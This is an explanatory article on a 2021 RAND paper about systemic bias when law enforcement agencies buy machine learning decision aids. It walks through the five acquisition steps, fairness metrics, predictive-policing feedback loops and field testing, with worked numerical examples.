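# The 2021 RAND Report on Bias in Acquiring Machine Learning Tools for Law Enforcement

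## What the report is and why it looks at purchasing

*Identifying Systemic Bias in the Acquisition of Machine Learning Decision Aids* is a 2021 policy paper from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in the United States. Douglas Yeung, Inez Khan, Nidhi Kalra and Osonde Osoba wrote it. They consider how a law enforcement agency buying software to help its officers make decisions can avoid products that treat some groups of people worse than others. They argue that the agency has to attend to bias throughout a purchase, from the first plan to the years of upkeep. They address their specific proposals to the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

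### The authors and the form of the paper

The four wrote the report as researchers at the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC). RAND runs the center and DHS sponsors it, according to RAND's *About the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center*. HSOAC is a "federally funded research and development center", meaning that an outside organization does research for a government department under a standing contract. In 2016 DHS awarded RAND $494.7 million to run HSOAC, and it later chose RAND again for a contract worth up to $495 million over five years, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Sticks With RAND To Lead Homeland Security FFRDC*.

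Acquisition is listed first among HSOAC's nine areas of work. Its staff help DHS plan purchases, review contracts and evaluate how purchased systems perform, so a paper on bias in purchasing is part of the center's usual work. DHS both funds the center and receives its advice, which may explain why the paper's proposals focus more on how DHS should buy machine learning tools than on whether it should. It is unclear from the abstract whether a particular DHS office commissioned the paper.

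The paper describes itself as a Perspective. RAND now publishes its perspectives in a series called "expert insights", which covers "timely policy issues", according to the series description accompanying Nguyen's *Student Veterans and the 90/10 Rule* (2025). RAND publishes research findings in a separate series, its research reports. The paper's abstract, as reproduced on the book-listing site Bookque, describes a "notional acquisition framework of five steps", meaning a simplified model of how a purchase runs. The abstract mentions no survey, no product test and no set of past purchases used to derive the steps. The paper is therefore best read as a structured argument, and evidence that its steps match real purchases or that its remedies work has to come from elsewhere.

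### The tools at issue

Much of the debate about bias in police software concerns four kinds of tool.

Face recognition gives an officer one or more known faces that resemble the face in a new photograph or video frame. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology*, the software detects a face, turns its features into a mathematical representation (a "template"), and compares that template with those of known faces. Crime forecasting, or "predictive policing", gives an officer the places, times or people for which the software predicts crime. Emily Silverman, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, quotes one legal definition that also covers predictions of who will be a victim. A risk score gives a police officer, probation officer or judge an estimate of how likely a person is to do something, such as commit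 another crime. A license plate reader photographs passing cars and alerts an officer when a plate appears on a list, for instance of stolen vehicles.

DHS has an interest in most of these. *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence for Homeland Security* (2024) reports on a survey, designed by RAND researchers in 2020, that asked Americans about the department's current and planned use of face recognition, plate readers, risk assessment and mobile phone location data. Crime forecasting has been used more by city police, and some cities had abandoned it by 2021. Los Angeles had dropped its system in 2020, after a decade, and Santa Cruz, California, had become the first US city to ban the technology.

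People can lose their liberty when these tools make mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, as of March 2026, most of them of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail. *AI Use in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Systems Requires Strong Safeguards*, from the Vera Institute of Justice, an advocacy group, also describes license plate readers that wrongly identify cars as stolen.

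### The terms in the title

Machine learning is the field that gives computers "the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed", a phrase the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2022), quotes in its guidance on bias. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* contrasts it with older software, for which a programmer writes the rules by hand. In machine learning, the developer supplies a large set of examples and the system derives its own rules from them. To build a risk score, a developer might supply thousands of old case files with a record of who was later arrested, and the software would find the combinations of facts that tend to precede an arrest. Because nobody wrote the rules down in advance, an agency buying the software cannot check them against a specification. It has to look at the examples and the test results.

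A decision aid is a tool whose output informs a human decision without making it. Khan and Osoba, with Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues, later advised the US military to consider machine learning as an aid to personnel decisions in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* (2023), because an organization can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet a fairness goal, which is harder to do with human judgment alone. But human review is a weaker safeguard than the term "decision aid" suggests, because people tend to defer to a machine's output. Oswald and Paul describe this "automation bias" in *Bias* (2025), a chapter on algorithms in criminal justice. They cite US cases where officers relied on a face match and made wrongful arrests, despite guidance that a match can never be the sole ground for an arrest.

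Acquisition covers more than signing a contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, includes leases as well as purchases, and systems that have yet to be built as well as finished ones. Its definition, which 18F, a former US government technology office, quotes in its purchasing guide, says that acquisition begins "at the point when agency needs are established" and continues through the administration of the contract. Yeung and his co-authors also include maintaining a system in daily use.

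Systemic bias consistently skews outcomes against a group. It comes from institutions, data or procedures, and can occur without anyone intending it. CNA, a consulting and research organization, gives a standard example in *The Use of Predictive Analytics in Policing Bulletin*. Police send more patrols to one neighborhood and so make more arrests there. Software that learns from the arrest records may then predict more crime in that neighborhood, even if its residents don't commit more and the officers all acted in good faith. NIST observes that efforts to fix biased AI have concentrated on data sets and algorithms, although institutions and human habits are also significant sources of bias.

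### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" can also mean statistical error, unequal error between groups, or unlawful discrimination. A buyer who doesn't distinguish these meanings can end up with a promise about one kind of bias and a test result for another.

In statistics, bias is a consistent gap between a model's predictions and the truth. This gap can affect everyone equally. For example, a license plate reader that regularly mistakes an 8 for a B is statistically biased, but there is no obvious reason it would harm one ethnic group more than another.

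Unequal error means that a tool is wrong more often about some groups than others. Oswald and Paul report an example from London, where the National Physical Laboratory evaluated the Metropolitan Police's face recognition system. The system scores how alike two faces are, and the police choose the threshold above which they treat a pair as a match. At a threshold of 0.6, the evaluators found that the system performed equitably across gender and ethnicity. At 0.56, ethnic disparities grew: of the 33 people the system falsely identified, 22 were Black, 8 were Asian and 3 were white. The software was the same at both settings, so its fairness depended partly on the threshold the police chose.

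Counts like these need a denominator. The usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of people who should not be flagged but are. Suppose a camera scans 10,000 people who are on no watch list, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and wrongly flags nine from each group. A vendor could truthfully advertise the overall false positive rate of 0.18 percent, even though the rate is 0.1 percent for group A and 0.9 percent for group B, nine times as high.

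Whether a tool discriminates unlawfully is a legal question that can't be decided from error rates alone. Oswald and Paul write that the United Kingdom's Equality Act requires considering the link between the biased algorithm and the treatment that the law prohibits. American law has its own tests. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* recounts the Loomis case in Wisconsin, in which a defendant objected that a risk score used gender as a factor. The court rejected the discrimination claim, stressing that gender made the model more accurate. COMPAS, the family of scores used in that case, is also the best-known example of unequal error rates. Journalists at ProPublica concluded in 2016 that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly predict further crimes by Black defendants as by white defendants. A court can therefore accept one feature of a tool while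 its error rates are still disputed. Police could also use a perfectly accurate plate reader in a discriminatory way by pointing it only at certain neighborhoods.

Tests of error rates can miss systemic bias. To measure whether a risk score is wrong, an evaluator needs to know who committed a crime, but usually has only a record of who was arrested. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, point out that most tests for racial bias in these scores effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, despite long-standing doubts that they are. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that bias enters both the data the tool learned from and the data the evaluator uses to test it, so the tool may pass.

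### Why the purchase matters

Government agencies buy much of their AI from companies. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (2024) puts federal contracts with private companies for services that rely on AI at more than $2 billion in fiscal year 2022, and finds that total spending on AI had grown nearly 2.5 times since 2017. Those figures cover the whole federal government and don't separate out spending on law enforcement or on tools of the kind described above.

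An agency that builds its own software can inspect the training data and change the design when it finds a problem, but one that buys software may see only what the contract allows. The vendor may treat its data as a trade secret, and may update the product without disclosing how the error rates have changed. The agency has more leverage before it signs, when it can ask for error rates by group, an account of where the training examples came from, and permission to run its own trial. Afterward, its officers come to rely on the vendor, which weakens its bargaining position. In a 2024 draft, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the White House, urged police to test AI tools in the field before fully adopting them. Whether police can do so on useful terms depends a good deal on the contract they signed.

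According to the report, bias gets into a system while developers build it and while officers use it, and the other stages of a purchase affect how much. The report does not claim that buying carefully eliminates bias. The London thresholds are consistent with this, since a careful contract would not have stopped the police from choosing 0.56.

A reasonable worry about the whole approach is that it assumes the agency will buy a tool. Oswald and Paul cite an earlier argument by Babuta and Oswald that attention to biased data may distract from the question of whether an algorithm suits a given policing task at all. The broad definition of acquisition partly addresses this, because if acquisition starts when an agency works out what it needs, the agency can still conclude that it needs something other than an algorithm.

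### Yeung's earlier work

Yeung, a behavioral scientist at RAND, had written about deliberate bias in *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, which Scientific American published on October 19, 2018. Yeung warned that someone might plant bias on purpose, by tampering with training data or by training a system on data already known to be skewed. Most discussion at the time concerned developers who cause harm without meaning to. A company might release biased data in the hope that competitors would use it and spoil their own products, and a foreign government might use the method to deepen social divisions. The attacker could plausibly deny intent because so much data is biased anyway. The article documents no such attack. Its more lasting point is that motive "may be beside the point". Yeung treated any bias as a structural flaw and called for "holistic solutions".

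The second piece is narrower and more practical. In *Face Recognition Technologies*, Yeung, Balebako and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature and sorted uses of face recognition by whether the person consents and whether the system compares one face with one stored image or searches among many. A passport check at a border, with consent and a single comparison, came out as the most accurate use and the least threatening to privacy. Picking faces out of an airport crowd came out as the least accurate and the most threatening. This ranking seems to conflict with the study's headline finding that every system requires a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. They defined undesirable bias as the inaccurate representation of a group of people because of demographic or other characteristics, which is closer to unequal error than to systemic bias. They also listed warning signs for policymakers,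 including poor training data and the lack of an accessible remedy for people the system misidentifies. They described the project as exploratory and left reviews of existing systems' accuracy to future work.

In a 2020 study, RAND researchers had already written that they wanted to help improve DHS's "acquisition and oversight" of face recognition, and that finding problems early makes it possible to reduce later risks, according to Biometric Update's *Protecting privacy, preventing bias in facial recognition essential, RAND study says*. RAND paid for the study with internal funds from its homeland security work, which the outlet described as indirect DHS funding.

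The 2020 study identified which uses of face recognition deserve suspicion. The 2021 paper widened the subject to machine learning in law enforcement generally, and it gave "early" a definite meaning by listing the stages at which a buyer can act: acquisition planning, solicitation and selection, development, delivery, and finally deployment, maintenance and sustainment.

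## Where bias can enter at each of the five steps

According to the RAND report, bias enters a system at two of the five steps, development and deployment, while the other three only affect how much bias enters. On this view, a badly written requirement doesn't itself bias the software, but it makes a vendor more likely to build a biased tool, or the agency more likely to accept one.

The vendor usually does the development, so the agency buying the tool has less control over bias that enters there. The agency controls deployment, but otherwise it has the most say over steps where bias enters only indirectly. Of those steps, planning is the worst fit for the distinction between bias entering directly and indirectly.

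### Acquisition planning

During planning, an agency works out what it needs, looks at what vendors sell and decides what the tool should predict. That last decision can greatly affect bias. A parole board may want to know who will commit another crime, but developers have to predict re-arrest instead. Even a tool that predicts re-arrest perfectly will rate people whom the police watch closely as riskier than others who behave the same way.

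Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that choosing such a target is policymaking, even though agencies treat it as an ordinary purchase. When a US agency writes a regulation, it generally has to notify the public, take comments and give reasons. Federal law exempts contracts from that process, and the purchasing rules that do apply mostly concern price and fair competition. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. An agency can therefore choose a target through a purchase without the public justification that a regulation would require.

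The report's evidence includes a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent 42 agencies in 23 states public records requests about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithms and substantial detail about their development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or what would count as success.

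In 2017, DHS proposed buying software to determine automatically whether a visa applicant would be a "positively contributing member of society". No database records that quality, so any vendor would have needed a stand-in, such as income or employment. The choice of stand-in would have determined which applicants fared worse.

In the report's framework, bias from a poorly chosen prediction target enters during development, when the vendor trains the model. But if the contract calls for a prediction of re-arrest, the vendor may have no way to keep that bias out. In that case, planning has already settled whom the tool will disadvantage. The report's wording allows for this, since a step that "influences" the extent of bias might determine nearly all of it. A buyer who took "influence" to mean a minor effect would underestimate the importance of planning.

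The choice of what to forecast can change which neighborhoods get more patrols. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) ran simulations using the same forecasting algorithm on different sets of Baltimore police records. The algorithm shifted patrols toward Black neighborhoods over time when given only aggravated assaults, but toward White neighborhoods in most scenarios when given all crimes. An agency would ordinarily choose between those two inputs when deciding what to forecast.

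A planning mistake is hard to spot later because the tool may predict the agency's chosen target well. Before approaching vendors, the agency can write down the outcome it cares about, the recorded event that will stand in for it, and which people might have more recorded events without having more of the outcome itself. It can also pick a target that depends less on policing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, recommends more confidence in studies that predict missed court dates or breaches of parole conditions than in those that predict reoffending. Missed court dates seem the better target of the two, since a parole officer who supervises someone closely will probably find more breaches.

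### Solicitation and selection

The agency now publishes its requirements, compares bids and chooses a vendor. The questions it asks vendors and the weight it gives their answers affect bias. If it scores bids only on price and overall accuracy, a vendor has little reason to look for differences in accuracy between groups, let alone report them.

In the Loomis case, the dispute over COMPAS went to Wisconsin's highest court without anyone establishing how the software used gender. The state said the tool compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender, but Mulligan and Bamberger found no mention of norming in the vendor's guide for practitioners and no evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated about the matter when it bought the system. A written question to bidders might have settled it at almost no cost.

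An agency can raise such questions through a statement of objectives, in which it sets out its goals and each vendor proposes the tasks and standards for meeting them. The advisory committee that later urged police to run field tests suggests this purchasing practice, and expects it to keep vendors mindful of responsible AI if the objectives cover bias (NAIAC, 2023). The format leaves more of the design to vendors. This helps when the objective is to measure error rates by group, but makes things worse when the objective is a vague judgment of character, as in DHS's visa proposal, which was also a statement of objectives.

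Mulligan and Bamberger point out that many agencies buy finished products. Most of the development is then over before the agency asks for bids, so the five steps no longer run in order. The agency can choose which model to buy but can't influence how the vendor built it. It can still ask how the software uses race and gender, and who decided how to weigh false alarms against missed cases.

### Development

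In this step, the developer chooses training examples, decides which facts the model may use, and fits the model to the data. Bias can enter even if the developer does all of this competently.

Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, each with 100 offenses a year. The police send 60 percent of their patrols to A and 40 percent to B, and as a result they record 60 offenses in A and 40 in B. A model trained on those records rates A as 50 percent riskier than B, although the true risk is equal. Collecting more records under the same patrol pattern would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

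Kristian Lum and William Isaac found a real example in Oakland, California, which Lum summarizes in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They gave a forecasting algorithm the city's recorded drug crimes, and it would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighborhoods. Estimates from public health data suggested that drug use was spread much more widely across the city. The comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live. Drug offenses are also probably an extreme case, because police discover many of them on their own, while burglary victims tend to call the police.

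It is less clear how much biased arrest records distort individuals' risk scores, and Neil and Zanger-Tishler report that few researchers have tried to measure the effect. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that bias in the COMPAS data was similar to the bias in arrests that earlier researchers had estimated from other measures of crime, and that the algorithm amplified the bias in the data. The similarity strongly suggests that biased arrests are the source, though the paper does not call it proof.

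Leaving race out of the model doesn't solve this, and adding more data can make it worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a rule for when a developer should drop a fact even though it improves the prediction of arrest. The fact should go if, after accounting for the other facts in the model, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. Home address may be such a fact. Suppose two people each have three prior arrests, and one lives where police patrol heavily. That person has probably committed fewer offenses than the other but is more likely to be arrested again. Including the address would therefore improve the model's predictions of arrest while making it less accurate about offending.

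The developer also decides whether one model can serve everyone. Mulligan and Bamberger describe how fraud detection software led the US Department of Agriculture in 2002 to bar several grocery stores serving East African Muslims from accepting food stamps. The software had flagged large purchases minutes apart and totals in even dollars, which suggested fraud in the general population. But these patterns were normal at the stores, because the women who shopped there often came in groups, bought halal meat in bulk and ordered it by the dollar amount instead of by weight.

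A buyer can ask for the sources and dates of the training data, the list of facts the model uses, and test results with and without location. Cabreros and colleagues stress that enforcing equity always involves trade-offs, and they provide a software tool for weighing them. The buyer can also ask who made these trade-offs, since the vendor will make them by default if the agency doesn't.

### Delivery

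At delivery, the agency decides whether to accept the system. The software doesn't become more biased at this point, so what matters is the test the agency uses to make that decision.

An easy test will miss the problem in the invented city. Suppose the vendor trains the model on some of the police records and checks its forecasts against the rest. The tool will pass because the forecasts and the records show the same 60/40 split. The agency needs to compare the forecasts with data its own officers didn't produce, such as a survey of crime victims.

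An agency also needs to test the tool on its own population. Consultants had told Wisconsin that COMPAS needed local testing, but the state used it in sentencing before doing any. The state supreme court allowed this on the condition that judges receive a warning. California's prison system was more careful and commissioned a study of COMPAS from Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden, who recommended against using the tool. They could not tell whether formulas derived from people on probation in New York would work for California's prisoners and parolees. They also found that the available California data excluded eight groups of inmates, including some with mental health classifications. They concluded that the tool measured something reliably, but that there was little evidence it measured what the vendor said it did.

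The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee has since drafted a checklist for police who want to run such tests. It covers how to find and measure risks but not what to do about them, so an agency would want the contract to specify what happens if the tool fails. The Council on Criminal Justice's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) also calls for independent experts to do the testing, so that the vendor doesn't test its own tool.

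### Deployment, maintenance and sustainment

Once the tool is in use, the agency chooses its settings, decides how staff should respond to its output and keeps it up to date. Each of these tasks can introduce bias that the tool didn't have when it was delivered.

Software often comes with default settings that nobody at the agency chose. Amazon's face recognition product, Rekognition, had a default match threshold of 80 percent, although its documentation recommended 99 percent or more for many law enforcement uses. Mulligan and Bamberger recount that researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used the default to compare members of Congress with a database of arrestees. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members, a disproportionate share of whom were Black or Latino. Office rules have similar effects. If judges must explain in writing every departure from a risk score, following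 the score is easier, and more of their decisions will reflect its errors.

### Feedback loops

The least visible problem develops slowly, once the police assign patrols according to the model. In the invented city, if they follow its estimates exactly, A again gets 60 percent of patrols, officers again record 60 offenses there and 40 in B, and the new year's data repeat the false gap. If they send A more than that share because it ranks first, say 70 percent, officers record 70 offenses there and 30 in B. A model trained on those records rates A as 133 percent riskier than B, even though crime has not changed.

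Osoba and Welser simulated this process in an earlier RAND report, *An Intelligence in Our Image* (2017). Osoba later co-authored the 2021 report. The simulation had two groups with the same crime rate. Police could not respond to every crime, so a "vigilance" setting, which started at a different level for each group, determined how likely they were to catch one. After each round, the system raised vigilance where it had recorded more enforcement. Over about 20 rounds, the gap between the two groups' enforcement rates kept growing. Osoba and Welser noted that the same procedure might be sensible for choosing where to drill for oil. The simulation shows that a reasonable-looking rule can produce a feedback loop, but it used no real police data, so it can't show how often this happens.

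Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a stronger result in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, one officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes found there so far. If the areas have equal crime rates, the system's estimate does not converge on the true rates. Its long-run value varies randomly between runs, and the average across runs equals the starting estimate. If the rates differ even slightly, such as 10 percent and 11 percent, the system eventually sends the officer only to the area with the higher rate.

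So proportional patrols are safe in the invented city only because the districts are exactly equal. If B has 110 offenses instead of 100, and the model is retrained each year on the previous year's records, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth every year. The original error disappears after about five years, but patrols keep shifting toward B. After 30 years, B gets 92 percent of the patrols, although it has only 52 percent of the crime.

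Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because those records don't depend on where officers go, but the effect depends on how much weight the reports carry in the data. If two areas have crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the first should get about 48 percent of patrols. Putting those rates into the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives it 46 percent if reports carry half the weight, 38 percent if they carry a tenth, and 9 percent if they carry a hundredth. This assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report crime, which may not be true. Semsar and colleagues cite a simulation of Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the true level of crime.

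Their own Baltimore study is closer to practice, and its results are mixed. They compared PredPol, a commercial forecasting method, with two versions of "hot spots" mapping, the simpler technique it was meant to improve on. Each method placed 40 or 400 simulated officers every day for 300 days, and the crimes those officers detected were added to the next day's data. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in most of them. But patrols became more unequally distributed among neighborhoods in all eight scenarios under PredPol, compared with six under the version of mapping that used only the past month's crimes. An agency that refuses to buy forecasting software may therefore keep a feedback loop it already has. If it buys the software after only a short trial, it may not notice that patrols become unequal faster.

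The simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes and does not account for the possibility that patrols deter crime. There is less evidence from the field. Semsar and colleagues also discuss a randomized trial by Jeffrey Brantingham and others, who found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm picked the hot spots and days when human analysts did. This is reassuring about how the algorithm compares with the analysts, but it doesn't address the effects of retraining the algorithm for years.

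A buyer can look for a feedback loop by checking whether patrols are becoming more concentrated while calls from the public are not. It can also correct for one if it logs where officers went and keeps the crimes they discovered separate from those residents reported. Ensign and colleagues show that changing the records that go into the software can prevent the runaway effect without changing the software, which is useful to an agency that can't see the code. In the invented city, the simplest correction is to divide each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 100 for both districts (60/0.6 and 40/0.4). Real patrols won't convert into recorded crimes so neatly, but any such correction requires the logs.

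Retraining also makes deployment harder to separate from development, because each time the vendor updates the model on new records, it repeats the step at which bias first entered. The agency's acceptance test results then apply to a version of the tool that is no longer in use.

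## What the report tells agencies to do

The RAND report proposes seven actions. Three are for DHS: set standards for measuring bias in law enforcement uses of machine learning, account for all the costs of biased outcomes, and develop and train staff in AI. The other four would suit any agency: track performance and evaluate it separately for each group, put certification labels on machine learning resources, assess impacts, and continuously "red-team" the system (deliberately try to make it fail). The abstract doesn't assign these actions to particular offices or steps of a purchase, but most fit naturally with a specific office and step.

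### Standards for measuring bias

A DHS-wide measurement standard would specify which errors to measure, for which groups, and how large a gap between groups is acceptable. DHS headquarters would have to write it, because components could not compare results if each wrote its own. The standard would be most useful during planning, since vendors could then include the cost of testing in their bids.

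An invented example shows why the wording matters. A contract limits the false positive rate to 2 percent, and the agency tests the tool on 10,000 people who should not be flagged. The tool flags 80 of the 8,000 people in group A (1 percent) and 80 of the 2,000 people in group B (4 percent). The overall rate is 1.6 percent, so the vendor has met the contract, although the tool wrongly flags people in group B at four times the rate for group A.

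The agency could instead apply the 2 percent limit to each group, and this tool would fail. Limiting only the ratio between the groups' rates would be a mistake, because the vendor could comply by raising group A's rate to 4 percent, which would help nobody. The standard also needs a minimum sample size for each group. If the agency had tested only 50 people from group B, it would have had a 13 percent chance of seeing no false positives among them.

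### Why DHS would have to choose a measure

The false positive rate is one of several measures of fairness, and a tool usually can't satisfy them all. Cabreros and colleagues sort the common measures into three classes. "Independence" means the tool flags the same share of each group. "Separation" means its error rates are the same for each group. "Sufficiency" means a flag is equally likely to be right for each group.

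The conflict arises when groups have different base rates, that is, when one group has a larger share of people the tool ought to flag. Suppose groups C and D have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in C and 100 in D will commit another crime. The tool has the same error rates for both groups: it flags 80 percent of the people who will commit another crime and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. In C it makes 160 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so a flag is right 67 percent of the time. In D it makes 80 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so a flag is right 47 percent of the time. The tool also flags 24 percent of C and 17 percent of D.

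The developer could make flags equally reliable by cutting the wrong flags in D from 90 to 40, but D's false positive rate would then be 4.4 percent against C's 10 percent. The general relation is:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the base rate, or the share of people the tool should flag, t is the share of those people it does flag, and v is the share of its flags that are correct. If two groups have the same v and t but different p, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool flags nobody wrongly or flags none of the people it should.

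This conflict was central to the dispute over COMPAS. As Cabreros and colleagues explain, a judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while defendants who will not reoffend want the same chance of avoiding a high score whatever their race. Both demands are reasonable, but differences in base rates between races force a choice between them. Those rates usually come from arrest records, so policing may have produced part of the differences.

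The best measure depends on what happens to people the tool flags. Cabreros and colleagues studied military promotions, where a positive prediction benefits the person, so they focused on people the algorithm wrongly passed over. A police flag more often leads to a stop or a search. For punitive uses like these, the data scientist Rayid Ghani prioritizes false positives, according to Built In's *Algorithmic Bias and the Tools Working to Prevent It*. That seems the right default for most of the tools DHS buys, though a tool that directs help to crime victims would need to prioritize false negatives.

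Any vendor could meet a standard that only prohibited "unfair bias" by reporting whichever measure its product passed. The Defense Department has a similar problem. Cabreros and colleagues found that its policies call for decisions that ignore race, reward merit and produce a force that resembles the country's population. They matched each aim to a different mathematical measure, concluded that an algorithm can't satisfy all three at once, and urged the department to state its priorities more precisely.

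The report also tests several corrections on simulated promotion data. Some nearly closed the gap in promotion rates with little loss of accuracy, but equalizing the groups' overall error rates widened it. Removing race from the data reduced accuracy and did little for fairness. The report warns that real cases will often involve a greater loss of accuracy, and it cites a 2017 study of risk scores which argued that meeting certain fairness measures would lead to more violent crime. Among the corrections applied to the model's output, those that worked best set a different threshold for each race, so a police agency that used them would probably face a legal challenge.

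Cabreros and colleagues still don't think human judgment alone is preferable. A developer can change an algorithm's threshold and immediately see the effect on each group. A promotion board told only that diversity is important may apply that advice inconsistently, and nobody can adjust its members' judgment as precisely. Human decisions also involve the same conflict between fairness measures, so an agency can't avoid it by refusing to buy software.

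This argument is strongest for an organization that controls both the algorithm and the data. A police agency may have bought a product it can't inspect, and its arrest records may be a poor basis for an audit. Correcting the algorithm also doesn't fix the judgment of the person who uses it. Cabreros and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County whose recommendations staff sometimes ignored.

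### Counting all the costs of bias

An agency comparing bids sees the price and its own running costs. If a plate reader wrongly identifies a car as stolen, the driver loses time and may have a frightening encounter with armed officers, but neither harm appears in the agency's budget. The office that makes the case for a purchase could estimate such harms during planning and use the estimate again when it scores the bids.

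Suppose the invented tool scans those 10,000 people every year, and each wrong flag costs the agency $100 and the person $400. A rival tool costs $20,000 more a year but wrongly flags 1 percent of each group, or 100 people instead of 160, and all 60 people it spares belong to group B. If the agency counts only its own costs, the rival saves it $6,000 a year, which is less than the extra price, so the agency would reject it. When the costs to the people flagged are included, the saving rises to $30,000 and the rival is worth buying.

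The arithmetic is easy, but the dollar values are hard to justify. If the agency values people's time by their wages, the same harm will get a lower dollar value when it falls on a poorer group. An average may also obscure rare but severe harms, such as Christopher Gatlin's long detention. An agency can choose values that justify a vendor it has already picked, so it should publish them before the bids arrive.

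### Training staff

DHS would need to train both the people who buy a tool and the officers who use it. Buyers need training before planning starts, so they understand why an overall rate of 1.6 percent isn't enough to judge whether a tool is biased. Officers need to learn before deployment how often a flag is wrong, which in group D was more than half the time, and they need refreshers when the vendor changes the product.

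Hiring people who already have these skills would be slow. Hiring acquisition staff takes 3 to 18 months, according to a 2023 DHS report cited by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Twelve of the 17 program managers GAO interviewed said slow hiring was a challenge.

Police elsewhere have often bought tools before training staff to use them. Of the agencies at an April 2026 roundtable on AI, 83 percent had formally deployed at least one AI tool, but 44 percent had given nobody AI-specific training (National Policing Institute, 2026). Agencies that attend such a roundtable probably use AI more than most, so the 83 percent figure may be high for police in general.

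Training becomes a formality when the vendor shows officers which buttons to press and the agency records who attended. A better check would be to give buyers a test report like the one in the example and see whether they notice the problem with group B. Agencies also lose knowledge when staff leave. GAO has recommended that DHS require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases so that other agencies can use those lessons.

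### Tracking performance by group

To track performance with disaggregated evaluation, the agency would regularly tabulate error rates for each group and each version of the software. It would do this from delivery until it stopped using the tool, with logs that the contract requires the vendor to supply. Collecting the figures need not be expensive. NAIAC (2024), the committee that advised the White House on AI, noted at an April meeting of its law enforcement subcommittee that many vendors can produce summary statistics automatically. The committee expected it would be harder to get local, state and federal agencies to report in the same way.

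Finding out when the tool was wrong is harder. A developer can test a weapons detector on bags whose contents are known, but police learn what is in a bag only if they can lawfully search it. If they search only the bags the tool flags, they won't learn which weapons it missed. Deciding which group an error affected also takes judgment. For example, someone testing a tool that selects vehicles has to decide whether to record the race of the driver, the owner or everyone inside.

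Tracking also achieves little if the agency can explain away every gap between groups. NAIAC warns that factors such as age or "gang presence" may account for these gaps, and that "measures of bias are not necessarily measures of injustice". That is fair, but gang members are often identified from police records, which may be biased too. To limit excuses, the contract can state in advance how large a gap will trigger an outside review or suspend use of the tool.

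### A checklist for field tests

On September 4, 2024, NAIAC unanimously approved the final version of its field-testing checklist, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The July draft had recommended that the White House budget office tell federal law enforcement agencies to run tests consistent with the checklist. The final version, *Findings and Recommendation* (2024), offers the checklist only as an example and recommends any field test that is transparent, compares the tool with a baseline, identifies its method and uses measures that matter to the community. NAIAC had no power to enforce either version.

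For example, a police department that wants to test crime forecasting software would use the checklist to first describe the tool and set limits on its use, including whether officers may cite a forecast to justify a search. It would attach its impact assessment and then define the baseline, which might be patrol areas chosen by the department's own analysts.

The department would next choose the strongest test it could manage. NAIAC ranks comparing a few cases with similar past ones among the weakest tests. A before-and-after comparison is better, but other conditions may change in the meantime, as they did during the pandemic for any department that adopted a tool in December 2019. The strongest test is a blind randomized trial, in which the department would randomly assign each day's patrol map to the software or the analysts, without telling officers which had produced it.

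The agency would then decide what to measure, using figures it could collect both with and without the software. Besides accuracy and differences between groups, it could measure complaints, use of force, officers' hours, and burdens on civilians such as fines, lost time and intimidation. Finally, it would set the length of the trial and a date for repeating it. NAIAC suggests basing the date partly on how quickly the tool is likely to change, which matters for software that the vendor keeps retraining.

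The main evidence that police can manage this kind of testing comes from Miami, where a study compared violent crimes investigated with and without the department's real-time crime center. The odds of clearing a case were 66 percent higher with the center's help. Jane Bambauer, who chaired the subcommittee, said the testing "wasn't onerous", according to FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*. An assistant chief of the Miami police sat on the subcommittee. The study measured solved cases, so it offers little evidence about how hard it is to measure bias, which requires data on people's race and on the tool's mistakes.

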